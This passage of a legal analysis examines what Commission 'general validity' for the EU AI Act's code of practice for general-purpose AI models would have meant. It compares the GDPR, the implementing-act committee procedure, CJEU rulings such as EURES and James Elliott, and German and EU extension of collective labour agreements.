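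Making the code the only way to prove compliance would also have fitted badly with the Act's treatment of harmonised standards. The Act treats codes as a stopgap until a standard is available, and gives the standard the stronger legal effect. Yet, as Ebers noted, companies may in theory develop their own technical solutions instead of following a standard. It would be strange if a company could disregard the permanent standard but not the temporary code. And if a standard had come out while the code was still exclusive, a company following only the standard would have been presumed to conform under Article 53(4), but the code's general validity would have prevented it from proving that it complied.

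That clash was not imminent because, as *The AI Act's GPAI Code* points out, the Commission's 2023 request for AI standards did not cover general-purpose AI models. But the lack of a standard would have made exclusivity harder on companies, since the code would have remained the only accepted method for longer. A developer that invented a better way of testing for dangerous capabilities could not have used it to prove compliance until the code was revised. Safety testing methods are still immature, so this would have been a serious drawback of uniformity.

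### General validity in the GDPR

The GDPR is the best outside evidence, because the phrase "general validity" came from there and has a specific use in that law. The Commission grants codes general validity under Article 40(9), and Article 40(10), reproduced in *CHAPTER IV Controller and processor*, requires it to ensure "appropriate publicity" for those codes. Neither paragraph makes a code compulsory.

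The main practical effect is on transfers of personal data abroad. Suppose a Spanish retailer wants a call centre in Morocco to handle its customers' complaints. The GDPR restricts the transfer of their data unless there are appropriate safeguards. Under Article 46(2)(e), an approved code of conduct can be such a safeguard if the call centre makes binding and enforceable commitments to apply it. If the call centre is not itself subject to the GDPR, Article 40(3) allows it to adhere to a code for this purpose only if a data protection authority has approved the code and the Commission has given it general validity.

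The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, described these two conditions in guidance on transfers. In the consultation draft, the Board (2021) explained that a code could serve this additional purpose after being approved and "having been granted general validity within the Union by the Commission". The final version, *Guidelines 04/2021 on Codes of Conduct as tools for transfers* (2022), likewise treats codes as one of several safeguards that organisations may choose. The call centre does not have to use a code. It can agree to standard contractual clauses with the retailer instead, as many companies do for such transfers.

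General validity in the GDPR therefore lets more companies use a code without restricting those that would rather not. This counts heavily against both an exclusive yardstick and a direct obligation, since anyone who favours either has to explain why the same words would restrict companies in the AI Act when they give companies an extra option in the GDPR.

The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 1/2019 on Codes of Conduct and Monitoring Bodies under Regulation 2016/679* (2019) also suggests that general validity does not make a code compulsory. The Board calls codes "voluntary accountability tools", alongside others such as certification. A company can use an approved code to help demonstrate GDPR compliance, but adherence does not guarantee compliance or protect the company from sanctions. This evidence is limited because the Board was describing codes in general and did not say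 what remains voluntary after a grant of general validity. The guidance spends less than a page on the Commission's role. Still, it would be surprising for the Board to leave out an effect as large as making a code compulsory.

This evidence is hard to apply to the AI Act because the main effect of general validity under the GDPR has no equivalent there. The Act has no comparable rules on transfers, and a foreign provider that places a model on the EU market is already subject to it. Such a provider could also sign the code from the start, so general validity would not have opened the code to anyone new.

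The GDPR suggests a second possible purpose, which Kutterer and Karathanasis call "jurisdictional effect". National authorities enforce the GDPR, and a Commission decision could give a code the same standing before all of them. This is close to the recognition reading. But they point out that under the AI Act, the Commission alone supervises the duties of general-purpose AI providers. Once it has found a code adequate, it has no other supervisors of those duties to persuade. Kutterer and Karathanasis thought the Commission's assessment would probably be enough even if a national regulator came across the code while investigating a high-risk AI system.

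If neither GDPR purpose suits the AI Act, lawmakers may have given "general validity" a new and stronger meaning, which could support treating the code as an exclusive yardstick. Or they may have copied the phrase without working out what it would do in its new context. The second explanation fits better with the hurried drafting of Article 56 and the lack of any sign that negotiators wanted to remove the choice they had just written into Articles 53(4) and 55(2).

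They could not have learnt much from experience either. Kutterer and Karathanasis reported in March 2025 that the Commission had never given a GDPR code general validity, nearly seven years after that law began to apply. Codes have functioned without it. For example, Belgium's data protection authority approved the EU Cloud Code of Conduct in 2021, and cloud providers have since used it as evidence of compliance. Lawmakers therefore took general validity from the GDPR into the AI Act before any code had held that status or any court had explained what it meant.

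### The French and German wording

EU laws are equally authentic in every official language, so a court faced with an unclear phrase in English can compare it with the other language versions. The German texts of the GDPR and the AI Act both use *allgemeine Gültigkeit* for the status that a GDPR code can have and that the Commission could give a code of practice under the AI Act. This supports the view that the AI Act's drafters took the phrase from the GDPR and meant the same thing by it.

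The French text of the GDPR uses *d'application générale*, "of general application", for codes, while that of the AI Act used *validité générale*, "general validity". Taken alone, the GDPR's phrase sounds stronger, because it could describe rules that apply to everybody, yet codes under the GDPR have remained voluntary. It is therefore hard to read the AI Act's milder phrase as making a code compulsory.

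The French wording may have changed simply because a translator working from the English text of 2024 wrote *validité générale* without checking how colleagues had rendered the phrase in 2016. Even so, the change weakens the idea that general validity was an established legal term with a fixed meaning, at least for French readers.

The German version of Article 56(6) is more helpful on whether the code could have been binding. It said that a code could be generally valid, not that it could be generally binding. The usual German word for "binding" is *verbindlich*. The German versions of the EU's founding treaties use it for regulations, which have general application and, separately, are binding in their entirety. German labour law uses the same root for its procedure for extending collective agreements to employers who did not sign them, the *Allgemeinverbindlicherklärung*, or declaration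 that an agreement is generally binding.

### The code as binding law

The labour-law procedure is the model for the most ambitious reading. Kutterer and Karathanasis suggested that general validity "could mirror" it by turning voluntary guidelines into enforceable standards for every provider of general-purpose AI models. They call the German procedure a "general validity mechanism", which makes it look as though the AI Act borrowed the term. The resemblance largely disappears in German, where the labour-law term refers to binding force rather than validity, so the comparison has to be justified mainly on policy grounds.

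General validity has some appeal as policy. Kutterer and Karathanasis worried that companies would stay out of the code for strategic reasons, expecting the authorities to pursue signatories who broke their promises before turning to anyone else. Companies that volunteered for higher standards would then face closer scrutiny than those that did not. A code that bound all providers would have removed the advantage of staying out and let the AI Office hold them to the same measures.

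They also argued from the structure of Article 56. Under Article 56(9), the Commission could adopt common rules for every provider if the AI Office found a code inadequate. They thought it would be odd if an inadequate code could lead to rules for every provider while an adequate one applied only to its signatories. Recital 117 gives this some support by presenting general validity and common rules as alternatives.

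But Article 56(9) is also the best argument against them. It lets the Commission provide "common rules for the implementation of the obligations" in Articles 53 and 55, which is the wording one would expect for measures that cover the whole industry. The sentence on general validity, three paragraphs earlier in Article 56(6), uses different words and lets the Commission approve a document that other people drafted for companies to sign. Some of that document's commitments make little sense for a company that has not signed, unless someone rewrites them.

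The Act's rules on fines raise a further difficulty for a directly binding code. In Kutterer and Karathanasis's summary, the Commission can fine providers who infringe the Act, fail to comply with requests for information, disregard its measures or deny it access to a model for evaluation. The list does not include breaking a commitment in a code. To fine the imaginary developer for failing to hire outside evaluators, the Commission would have had to treat that failure as an infringement of Article 55 itself. The dispute would then have been about whether in-house testing satisfied Article 55, a question that a directly binding code was supposed to make irrelevant.

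The concern about free-riding is also weaker than it first appears, because non-signatories must still show how they meet the Act's duties. Signing brings scrutiny, but the Commission can take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine, an advantage that non-signatories give up. These incentives may not be strong enough, but they suggest that lawmakers chose to make signing attractive.

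*The AI Act's GPAI Code* calls both its own reading and the narrower GDPR-style reading "defensible", and later describes the code as a voluntary instrument that leaves companies free to demonstrate compliance by other means. The two authors had asked the Commission what general validity meant, and it had promised further guidance. About three weeks after their article appeared, the Commission's questions and answers included the fuller explanation that ruled out a presumption of conformity and kept other routes open. It is unclear whether this was a response to the two authors.

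On the available evidence, general validity most likely meant recognition, and granting it would have changed little for companies such as Meta. They would still have felt pressure to follow the code. Ebers expected a generally valid code to shape how the Commission interpreted and enforced the Act in practice. He noted that companies usually follow harmonised standards because justifying their own solution is expensive and administratively difficult. The imaginary developer might have been fully entitled to rely on its in-house tests and still decided that outside evaluators would cost less than a long argument with the AI Office. But it would face much the same choice today, when the Commission has found the code adequate but has never made it generally valid.

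## How the Commission would have had to act, and what it could not add

In August 2025 the Commission endorsed the code by publishing an opinion. To give the code general validity, it would have had to adopt an implementing act. The Commission would have had to put a draft to the member states and, if a government or company challenged the act, defend it before the Court of Justice. The EU's treaties also limit what an implementing act may contain, and those limits affect whether general validity could have forced non-signatories to follow the code.

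### From draft to adoption

Article 56(6) called for the examination procedure under Article 98(2). As the European Union's *Article 98 Committee procedure* (2024) shows, that provision simply applies Article 5 of an older law on how member states control the Commission, *Regulation (EU) No 182/2011* (2011). The procedure has these steps:

1. A Commission official, who chairs the committee but has no vote, sends the draft to the member states' representatives, normally at least 14 days before they meet.
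2. Until the committee gives its opinion, members may suggest changes and the chair may amend the draft. The chair must look for a version with the widest possible support.
3. The committee votes. If its opinion is positive, the Commission must adopt the act. If it is negative, the Commission may not. If neither side has enough votes, there is no opinion, and the Commission may usually decide for itself.
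4. If the vote stops the draft, the chair can bring an amended version back within two months, or send the draft to an appeal committee within one month.
5. The appeal committee, in which the member states also vote, has two months from the referral to give its opinion. The Commission must adopt the act after a positive opinion, may not after a negative one, and may choose if there is none.

The Commission did not have to propose an act at all, but a favourable vote would have ended that freedom.

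A positive opinion needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. A negative opinion needs the same double majority against the draft. States with more than 35% of the population can block a positive opinion, but only if there are at least four of them.

Suppose France, Germany and Italy, which had pushed for codes in 2023, had opposed giving this one general validity. They have about 47% of the EU's population, so the other 24 states could not have reached the required 65%. The draft would still have passed, because blocking it would have taken at least four states. If Malta, with about 0.1% of the population, had joined them, the committee would have delivered no opinion.

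| States voting against | States voting for, and their share of the population | Opinion | What the Commission could do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, Germany, Italy | 24 states, 53% | Positive | It had to adopt the act |
| France, Germany, Italy, Malta | 23 states, 53% | None | It could adopt the act, unless a special bar applied |
| The 14 smallest states | 13 states, 88% | None | It could amend the draft or go to the appeal committee |
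| All except France and Spain | 2 states, 26% | Negative | It could amend the draft or go to the appeal committee |

The 14 smallest states have only about 12% of the population, but they could have stopped the draft in committee because the Commission may not adopt an act that a simple majority of member states opposes. The four states in the Malta example could only have denied the Commission a positive opinion.

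Lawmakers can strengthen a blocking minority by forbidding the Commission to adopt an act when the committee gives no opinion. The European Union's *Article 17 Committee procedure* shows that another EU law has such a clause, but Article 98 of the AI Act does not.

The European Parliament has no vote in this procedure. Under Regulation 182/2011, the Parliament or the Council may tell the Commission that a draft exceeds its powers. The Commission must then review the draft and say whether it will keep, amend or withdraw it. If it keeps the draft, the Parliament can only go to court.

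### The rule on health and safety

Regulation 182/2011 also forbids the Commission to adopt an act concerning "the protection of the health or safety of humans, animals or plants" without an opinion from the committee. This rule might have applied to the code, because the Safety and Security chapter covers risks such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon.

The regulation's wording provides an argument against applying the bar in Article 5. Article 2, on when to use the examination procedure, lists both "security and safety" and protection of the health or safety of humans, animals or plants. Article 5 lists only the protection of health or safety. Lawmakers may therefore have wanted to leave general security measures out of the bar, and protecting a model from hackers looks like such a measure.

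The bar has mostly mattered for a different kind of decision. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission on the Working of Committees During 2013*, the Commission had referred 23 drafts to the appeal committee, and all but two concerned health and consumer protection. Genetically modified food and pesticides were typical subjects. A code on testing AI models has little in common with these, but past disputes don't define the limits of the rule.

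The bar would probably have covered an act approving the whole code. It applies to any act that "concerns" human health or safety, even if the act also deals with other things, and it is hard to argue that the code's provisions on preventing biological attacks do not concern health or safety. If the Commission could have approved chapters separately, the bar would not have covered an act limited to the Transparency and Copyright chapters.

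In practice the bar would mainly have caused delay. In the Malta example, the Commission would have had to amend the draft or take it to the appeal committee. If that committee also failed to reach an opinion, the Commission could have adopted the act. The extra step could have taken three months.

The Commission might still have dropped a draft with so little support, because nothing obliged it to give the code general validity. In a proposal to change the procedure, it called such deadlocks "particularly problematic" on politically sensitive matters, including health and safety, but it was complaining that the law sometimes obliged it to decide on an authorisation when the member states could not agree.

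### Detail without additions

Even if the member states had agreed unanimously, the Commission could not have put whatever it liked in the act. Article 291 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) allows implementing acts where a law needs uniform conditions for its implementation. Changing the law itself requires either new legislation or a delegated act under Article 290, which lets the Commission supplement or amend non-essential parts of a law. The AI Act uses delegated acts for some purposes, such as changing the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, but it provided only for an implementing act to give the code general validity.

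The Court of Justice (CJEU) explained the limit in *Parliament v Commission* (2014). The case was about EURES, a European network of employment services that helps people find work in other member states. An EU regulation required national employment services to cooperate, and the Commission adopted an implementing decision on how the network would operate. The Parliament argued that the decision added to the regulation, for example by letting private employment agencies join.

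The CJEU held that an implementing act may provide further detail on a law if it complies with the law's essential general aims and is necessary or appropriate for implementing the law. The act may not supplement or amend the law, even in its non-essential parts.

The CJEU ruled for the Commission on every point. The regulation did not reserve cooperation to public bodies, so the court treated admitting private agencies as a matter of detail. It also let the Commission include "complementary services" that the regulation did not require, noting that national services generally offered more than the legal minimum and that the additional ones were optional.

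The judgment gives the Commission considerable freedom where a law is silent, and it makes detail hard to distinguish from addition. But the disputed measures all gave the network more options or organised its work, and none took away a choice that the regulation had expressly given someone.

### Ebers's case against the third draft

On Verfassungsblog, Ebers used this limit to argue that the Commission should not approve the third draft of the code unchanged. He accepted that its measures might be reasonable, but objected that some created duties the AI Act did not contain, so approving them by implementing act would be an "unconstitutional overreach". He called the draft a possible "Trojan horse" for reshaping the Act without going through the legislature.

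He had three main examples, one on safety and two on copyright. Two of the measures survived into the final code:

| Measure in the third draft | Ebers's objection | Final code |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain an external assessment of systemic risk before release | Article 55 requires adversarial testing, not outside assessors | Still requires external model evaluations, with two exemptions |
| Make reasonable efforts to check whether the crawler that collected protected content obeyed robots.txt | The Act has no such duty | Dropped for data that others collected |
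| Reduce the risk that systems built on the model repeatedly produce infringing content, and ban such uses in the terms and conditions | Neither the Act nor the EU's 2019 copyright directive makes model providers responsible for this | Kept in a revised form, with safeguards against infringing output and a ban on infringing uses |

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted that the code still requires external evaluation "in most cases", despite earlier discussions about removing the requirement. According to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a signatory can do without outside evaluators if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply with the code, or if it cannot find a suitably qualified evaluator. A company therefore cannot avoid external evaluation just because it prefers its own testers.

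Whether these measures would have made an implementing act unlawful depends on the legal effect of general validity. If it only recognised the code as one way to prove compliance, Ebers's argument has a gap, because the code could include measures that go beyond the Act without the implementing act imposing them. A company that objected to those measures could prove compliance another way. The CJEU's treatment of the optional EURES services supports this. So does Article 56(2), under which codes should cover "at least" the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, although that phrase could also refer to other duties in the Act.

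Ebers answered that companies would in practice feel pressure to follow the code anyway. That is a fair concern, but pressure to follow a voluntary code does not by itself amend the law. The pressure would matter more if the AI Office began rejecting good alternatives simply because they differed from the code. A company could then challenge the rejection.

His argument is much stronger against a directly binding code. Such a code would have placed a new duty on the imaginary developer with the in-house testing team to hire outside evaluators. The Commission could have replied that Article 55 does not specify who must do the testing, just as the EURES regulation did not specify who could join the network. But recital 114 of the Act mentions both internal and independent external testing, as appropriate. Requiring outside evaluators would have overridden that choice in most cases, which looks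 more like an addition than a detail.

The surviving copyright measure would have faced a similar problem. A provider could reasonably decide that warning its customers about infringement is part of the copyright policy that Article 53 requires. But Article 53 does not clearly require every provider to ban infringing uses in its terms and conditions, and the Commission could not have created that duty by approving the code.

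### Removing the other ways to comply

Treating the code as the only measure of compliance would have removed companies' option to use alternative adequate means under Articles 53(4) and 55(2), rather than giving them a new duty. An implementing act that ruled out all such means would have contradicted the text of the Act, which the CJEU's test does not allow.

A defender of exclusivity could answer that Article 56(6), not the implementing act, would have removed the option. Lawmakers may limit an option they created. On this view, they had already decided that a generally valid code would exclude other means, and the Commission would only have triggered that effect.

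This is a serious answer, but it depends on lawmakers having made a clear decision in Article 56(6), and "general validity" is a vague basis for removing an express right. Lawmakers also could not have used Article 56(6) to let the Commission amend the Act by implementing act, because Article 291 TFEU does not allow it. If they had wanted the Commission to decide whether the alternatives in Articles 53(4) and 55(2) remained available, a delegated act would have been the obvious instrument. EU courts prefer an interpretation that keeps a law consistent with the treaties, which here means one that leaves the alternatives open.

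The Commission could still have used an implementing act to add useful detail. For example, it might have confirmed which parts of the code corresponded to which paragraphs of Article 55. Signatories would then have known what evidence to submit, and non-signatories would have been no worse off.

### How a non-signatory could have sued

Under Article 263 TFEU, a company can ask the EU's courts to annul an act of the Commission, generally within two months of its publication. Member states, the Parliament and the Council can sue without showing that the act affects them, as the Parliament did over EURES. For a general, non-legislative act like this one, a company would normally have had to prove that the act directly affected its legal position and needed no further implementing measures.

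If general validity was only recognition, the act would have changed nothing for Meta, which had not signed the code, and the court would probably have dismissed Meta's case without considering whether the act was lawful. To be heard, Meta would have had to argue both that general validity did restrict it and that an act with that effect was illegal.

The Commission could have argued in its defence that Meta remained free to comply in other ways. It might have won with that argument, but Meta would still have got most of what it wanted, because the Commission could hardly have told the AI Office afterwards to treat the code as compulsory.

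A company could also have waited for a fine and then challenged the implementing act. Article 277 TFEU allows a party to challenge a general act on which a decision against it relies, even after the two months have passed. If the Commission had fined the imaginary developer for not hiring outside evaluators, the developer could have argued that the implementing act unlawfully added this duty to Article 55. Article 101 of the AI Act gives the Court of Justice unlimited jurisdiction over fines on providers of general-purpose AI models, so the Court could have cancelled, reduced or increased the fine.

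By waiting, the company would have avoided having to prove a direct effect in advance, but it would have risked a large fine. A win would also have achieved less, because annulment makes an act void for everyone, whereas a successful challenge under Article 277 only prevents the Commission from relying on the act in that case.

### Standards, codes and EU law

Both kinds of case would have challenged a Commission act. It is less clear what a court could do with the code itself, which independent experts wrote. The closest precedents concern harmonised standards, which also come from outside the EU institutions.

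*James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016) arose from the construction of a youth centre in Ballymun, Dublin. Irish Asphalt supplied crushed rock for the foundations. Cracks appeared in the floors and ceilings, and the builder, James Elliott Construction, spent €1.5 million on repairs. The Irish High Court found that the mineral pyrite in the rock had caused the damage, and that the rock did not meet an Irish standard based on a European one. On appeal, Ireland's Supreme Court asked the CJEU whether it had the power to interpret the European standard.

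The CJEU held that it could, because the standard was part of EU law. Products that met the standard benefited from a presumption of conformity, so courts had to look at the standard to know whether the presumption applied. The Commission had also requested the standard, supervised its preparation and published its reference in the Official Journal. Manufacturers could prove compliance in other ways, but the CJEU did not think this removed the standard's legal effects.

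Ebers thought there was "little doubt" that the CJEU would treat the code in the same way once the Commission had approved it. He concluded that the drafting process had to respect the rule of law and found that it fell short. A detailed EU regulation governs how standards bodies work, but the Act gave the code's drafters hardly any procedural rules. A committee vote would have given the member states a formal check on the finished code, but it could not have corrected the way the code was drafted.

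The comparison with standards is weaker than Ebers suggested, because the presumption of conformity was central to the reasoning in *James Elliott* and the code does not create one. The Commission's supervision is a better point of comparison, since the AI Office organised the drafting and the Commission assessed the final text.

The CJEU may not need a presumption to interpret the code. In *James Elliott*, the court restated that it can interpret non-binding measures, and measures from outside bodies if they implement EU law. The code fits that description reasonably well because the Act provides for it and lets companies use it to demonstrate compliance. An implementing act would have strengthened this argument.

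Lawyers disagree about how much follows from calling a standard part of EU law. The *Legal opinion on the European system of harmonised standards* (2024) argues that *James Elliott* concerned only the CJEU's jurisdiction to answer questions from national courts. This narrow reading is hard to reconcile with the later *Public.Resource.Org* judgment, C-588/21 P. That case did not come from a national court, yet the CJEU relied on harmonised standards' status as part of EU law to require free public access to them. Verfassungsblog's *The Fall of The Great Paywall for EU Harmonised Standards* (2024) calls the ruling's reach "somewhat ambiguous". The ruling would have changed little for the code, which anyone can already read for free.

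Neither judgment makes a voluntary standard compulsory. In *James Elliott*, the CJEU held that the European standard did not bind the Irish courts in how they established a breach of contract. Meta could therefore have accepted that the code was part of EU law and still refused to follow it. That status would matter more to companies that mention the code in their contracts. If a provider sold a bank access to a model and promised to follow the Safety and Security chapter, and the two later disagreed about what the chapter required, a national court might be able to ask the CJEU to interpret it.

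## How labour agreements are extended to non-signatories, and how the AI Act power differed

The idea that general validity could have made the code binding on every provider comes from labour law. In many European countries, the state can make an agreement between a trade union and an employers' association binding on employers outside the association. Lawyers call this extension. Kutterer and Karathanasis had the German version in mind when they suggested that the code might become enforceable against the whole industry.

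A collective agreement sets pay, holidays and other working conditions. It normally binds only employers who signed it or belong to an association that did, so other employers can undercut them by paying less. Suppose a union and a roofers' association agree on €20 an hour. A firm outside the association can pay €17 and offer cheaper roofs, and if it wins enough work, the association's members have a reason to leave. If the state extends the agreement, the outside firm must pay its roofers €20 too, and they can sue for any shortfall.

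Germany's law on posted workers has its own procedure for extending agreements. One of the law's aims is "fair and effective conditions of competition", in the federal labour ministry's translation. People who worry about AI companies staying out of the code have a similar concern, because a developer that skips outside evaluation may be able to release a model sooner than a rival that pays for it.

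### Section 5 of Germany's Collective Agreements Act

The main German rule is section 5 of the Collective Agreements Act. In the current text, reproduced by the legal publisher Haufe, the procedure is as follows:

1. The union and the employers' side jointly ask the federal labour ministry to declare their agreement generally binding.
2. The ministry lets affected employers and workers, interested associations and the labour authorities of the federal states comment in writing and at a public hearing.
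3. A committee of six, with three members from the national employers' organisations and three from the national union organisations, must approve the extension. Either side can therefore block it.
4. The ministry decides whether the extension appears necessary in the public interest. If the labour authority of an affected federal state objects, the ministry also needs the consent of the whole federal government.
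5. The ministry publishes its decision together with the rules that now apply to everyone.

Under the law, an extension is usually in the public interest if the agreement has become the predominant influence on working conditions in its field, or if it needs protection against the effects of harmful economic developments. Even then, the ministry "may" extend the agreement but does not have to.

Under section 5(4), the rules of an extended agreement also cover employers and workers within its scope whom it did not bind before. They remain covered until the agreement expires, unless the ministry ends the extension earlier with the committee's approval.

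A stricter rule applies to agreements on joint funds, which collect contributions from employers to pay for benefits such as holidays and training. If the ministry extends one of these agreements, employers must follow it even if a different collective agreement already binds them.

Until August 2014, employers bound by the agreement also had to employ at least 50% of the workers it covered, though the ministry could waive this in a social emergency. JILPT, a Japanese labour research institute, explains that the government relaxed the conditions because agreements were increasingly failing to meet them. According to the research service of the German parliament (Deutscher Bundestag, 2014), the governing coalition first planned to presume a special public interest in particular where the parties could credibly show coverage of at least 50%. The final law contains no percentage, and the ministry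 can now also take account of firms that follow the agreement voluntarily.

The Netherlands normally extends an agreement only if the employers that signed it employ about 60% of the workers concerned, although 55% can be enough. France sets no such minimum, but employers' associations can block an extension if their members employ more than half of the workers at all the affiliated firms in the sector.

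Extension is rare in Germany. *The declaration of general applicability of collective agreements is an exceptional instrument*, by the country's employers' confederation, BDA, reports around 78,000 collective agreements in force and 443 extended ones in 2017. It stresses that the constitution protects the right to stay out of an employers' association as well as the right to join one.

A newer German law puts pressure on companies outside collective agreements without extending the agreements to them. Since 1 May 2026, companies that win federal contracts worth €50,000 or more have had to offer collectively agreed working conditions even if no agreement binds them (CMS, *German Act on Compliance with Collective Bargaining Agreements passed*, 2026). A company can avoid that duty by not bidding for such contracts, whereas the only sure way to avoid an extended agreement is to leave the trade.

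### The construction-industry rulings of 2016

The most heavily litigated German extensions concern SOKA-BAU, the construction industry's social welfare fund. Building workers often change employers, and many leave the industry before they retire, so they struggle to earn a full holiday or a supplementary pension from any one firm. The fund therefore collects contributions from every construction employer, as the European Court of Human Rights explained in *Case of Geotech Kancev GmbH v. Germany* (2016), and workers keep what they have earned when they change firms. The holiday scheme has existed since 1949.

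The fund cannot do this if only association members pay, so the labour ministry repeatedly extended the agreement behind it. Germany's Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) declared the extensions of 2008 and 2010 invalid in its *Beschluss vom 21. September 2016* (2016). Most of the applicants were people and companies outside the signatory associations from whom the fund was demanding contributions.

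One of the court's reasons was that nobody senior enough had approved the extensions. The head of a ministry unit had signed both, and had also chaired the 2008 meeting of the committee of employers and unions. The court treated extending an agreement as law-making, which needs democratic legitimacy. The minister or a state secretary therefore has to consider and approve the extension, whatever the agreement contains.

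The other reason was the 50% threshold, which still applied in those years. The ministry had worked with these figures:

| Extension and source for the total | Workers at association members | All workers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008, official statistics | 345,302 | 660,861 | 52.25% |
| 2010, official statistics | 329,238 | 678,324 | 48.54% |
| 2010, the fund's own count | 329,238 | 514,526 | 63.99% |

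In 2010, the extension failed the test on the official statistics but passed it easily on the fund's count. The ministry chose the fund's count, arguing that the official statistics included business owners, self-employed craftsmen and family members, most of whom the agreement did not cover.

But the fund had counted only workers at firms that took part in its scheme. The associations had asked the ministry to exempt certain firms from the extension, even though those firms fell within the agreement's scope. The court held that the total had to include every worker within that scope, whether or not the extension exempted the employer. Leaving out the exempt firms made the total too small and the share too high.

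On the same day, the Bundesarbeitsgericht (2016) also declared the 2014 extension invalid, for similar reasons. In January 2017 it invalidated the 2012 extension and one from 2013, finding that the ministry had no sound basis for assuming that the 50% threshold had been met. The German parliament rescued the fund a few months later by passing a law that imposed the agreements retroactively.

A threshold of this kind would have been even harder to apply to the code, because it is not obvious how to measure the signatories' share of the industry. Counting providers would give a start-up the same weight as Google, while counting users or computing power would leave the decision to a few very large companies. Article 56(6) avoided the problem by requiring no support from providers. This makes sense if general validity did not bind non-signatories, but would be strange if it did.

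### Geotech and the right to stay out

Geotech Kancev was a small German company that drilled for soil samples. It belonged to no employers' association, but the extended construction agreement covered drilling, so the company owed the fund 19.8% of its gross wage bill. In 2007 a labour court ordered it to pay €63,625.58 in arrears for September 2002 to March 2004. The company became insolvent in 2010 and blamed this debt.

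Geotech complained to the European Court of Human Rights that having to finance a fund controlled by associations it had not joined violated its freedom of association, which includes a right not to join. Geotech had to pay like a member but could not influence how the fund protected its interests. It also argued that the contributions violated its right to property.

The court unanimously found no violation of either right. On freedom of association, it reasoned that Geotech did not have to join any association and that the contributions were not in effect membership fees. The fund could spend them only on running the schemes and paying benefits, and Geotech could claim money back for benefits it gave its own workers. Non-members got the same information as association members, and public authorities supervised the fund. The court accepted that the extension gave Geotech some incentive to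 join an association to have a say, but considered this too remote to undermine the freedom not to join.

The court accepted that the compulsory contributions interfered with Geotech's property rights. It still found them proportionate, because they served the social protection of all construction workers and because states have wide discretion in economic and social policy.

The judgment came less than four months before the German rulings but does not conflict with them. The Strasbourg court largely left it to the German courts to decide whether the ministry had followed German law, and the debt in its case arose years before the extensions that the Federal Labour Court struck down. Under the two cases, a state may bind outsiders without violating their human rights, but it has to respect the conditions in its own legislation.

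Meta would have had a weaker complaint than Geotech under freedom of association, because following the code does not mean joining an organisation or paying contributions to one. Meta's better arguments would have been that the Commission had exceeded its powers under the AI Act or had interfered too far with Meta's freedom to do business.

### Alemo-Herron and the employer without a seat

That freedom was decisive in *Alemo-Herron*, a 2013 CJEU case. Mark Alemo-Herron and his colleagues worked in leisure services for the London Borough of Lewisham. Their contracts tied their pay to collective agreements reached by the National Joint Council, a local government negotiating body. Lewisham outsourced the services, and after a second transfer the workers' employer became Parkwood Leisure, a private company.

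The Council then agreed a pay rise, and Parkwood refused to pay it. The employment barrister Jupp (2013) explains in *Alemo Herron v Parkwood Leisure CJEU* that Parkwood could not take part in the negotiations because it was a private-sector employer. The UK Supreme Court asked the CJEU whether EU law on business transfers allowed the workers to claim the rise.

The CJEU ruled in Parkwood's favour. According to *CJEU*, an entry in the case-law database of the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA), the court held that a member state may not make such clauses enforceable against a new employer who cannot take part in negotiating the later agreements. It relied on Article 16 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects the freedom to conduct a business, including freedom of contract. Parkwood had to be able to defend its interests when its workers' conditions were being set, and it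 could not. The court also thought that a move from the public to the private sector would require significant changes.

*Alemo-Herron* does not make extension unlawful, even though Parkwood did not have to pay and Geotech did, because the two cases differ in both the employer's influence and the source of the obligation. Geotech could have joined an employers' association and gained some influence over the agreement, whereas Parkwood could not. Parkwood's obligation came from a clause in contracts it had inherited, and no public authority had decided that the new pay scales should apply to outsiders.

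Later case law makes it harder to draw a broad rule from Parkwood's win. In *Asklepios Kliniken Langen-Seligenstadt GmbH v Ivan Felja* (2017), the CJEU allowed clauses that bind a new employer to later collective agreements if national law lets that employer adjust the terms both by agreement with the workers and unilaterally. O'Connor, a legal scholar at the University of Essex, argues that claims about Article 16 as a radical tool in employment law have both exaggerated and underplayed its role.

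If general validity had bound non-signatories, Meta could have invoked Article 16 of the Charter directly against the Commission, because the Charter applies to the EU's own institutions. But Meta would have struggled to compare its position to Parkwood's, because providers could take part in drafting the code. The AI Office held workshops where providers met the experts who chaired the work. Providers could argue for changes, although the chairs did not have to accept them.

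A company that entered the EU market later would have had a stronger case. The AI Office admitted providers to the process only if they had operations in the EU or planned to have them, so a developer that first decided to enter the market in 2026 could not have influenced the July 2025 text. It might still have lost, since businesses routinely have to obey rules made before they existed. But those rules normally come from a legislature or from a body that the legislature has clearly given the task of making them.

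In *Alemo-Herron*, the parties disputed whether Parkwood had to follow new agreements as they appeared or only the one in force at the time of the transfer. Article 56(6) left a similar question open because it did not specify whether general validity would have covered later versions of the code. If general validity had bound non-signatories, it would have been safer to limit it to the version the Commission approved. Otherwise the drafters of the next version could have changed companies' duties without another vote by the member states.

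### Extension at EU level

The EU has its own procedure for turning an agreement between employers and unions into general rules. European umbrella associations negotiate, but Max-EuP 2012's *Collective Labour Agreements* explains that there are no genuine European collective agreements with direct legal force. To apply to employers across the Union, an agreement needs action by national negotiators or the EU institutions.

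Article 155(2) TFEU allows the Council to implement a labour agreement by a decision if the signatories jointly request it, the Commission proposes it, and the agreement concerns certain areas of social policy. In practice the Council has used directives, which member states write into national law for all the employers concerned. The Parliament is informed but has no vote.

UEAPME, an association of small and medium-sized businesses, challenged the use of this procedure in case T-135/96. Three large European organisations, two for employers and one for unions, had agreed on minimum rules for parental leave in 1995, and the Council turned the agreement into a directive in 1996. UEAPME, which was not included in the final negotiations, asked the EU's Court of First Instance to annul the directive, arguing that the signatories did not adequately represent small firms.

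The court dismissed the case in 1998 because UEAPME could not show that the directive affected it individually. It also reasoned that, since the Parliament does not take part, democratic legitimacy has to come from the employers' and workers' organisations. The Commission and the Council must therefore check that the signatories, taken together, are sufficiently representative for the agreement in question, and must refuse to implement it if they are not. The court found the three signatories representative enough, partly because the main employers' organisation also had small firms as members.

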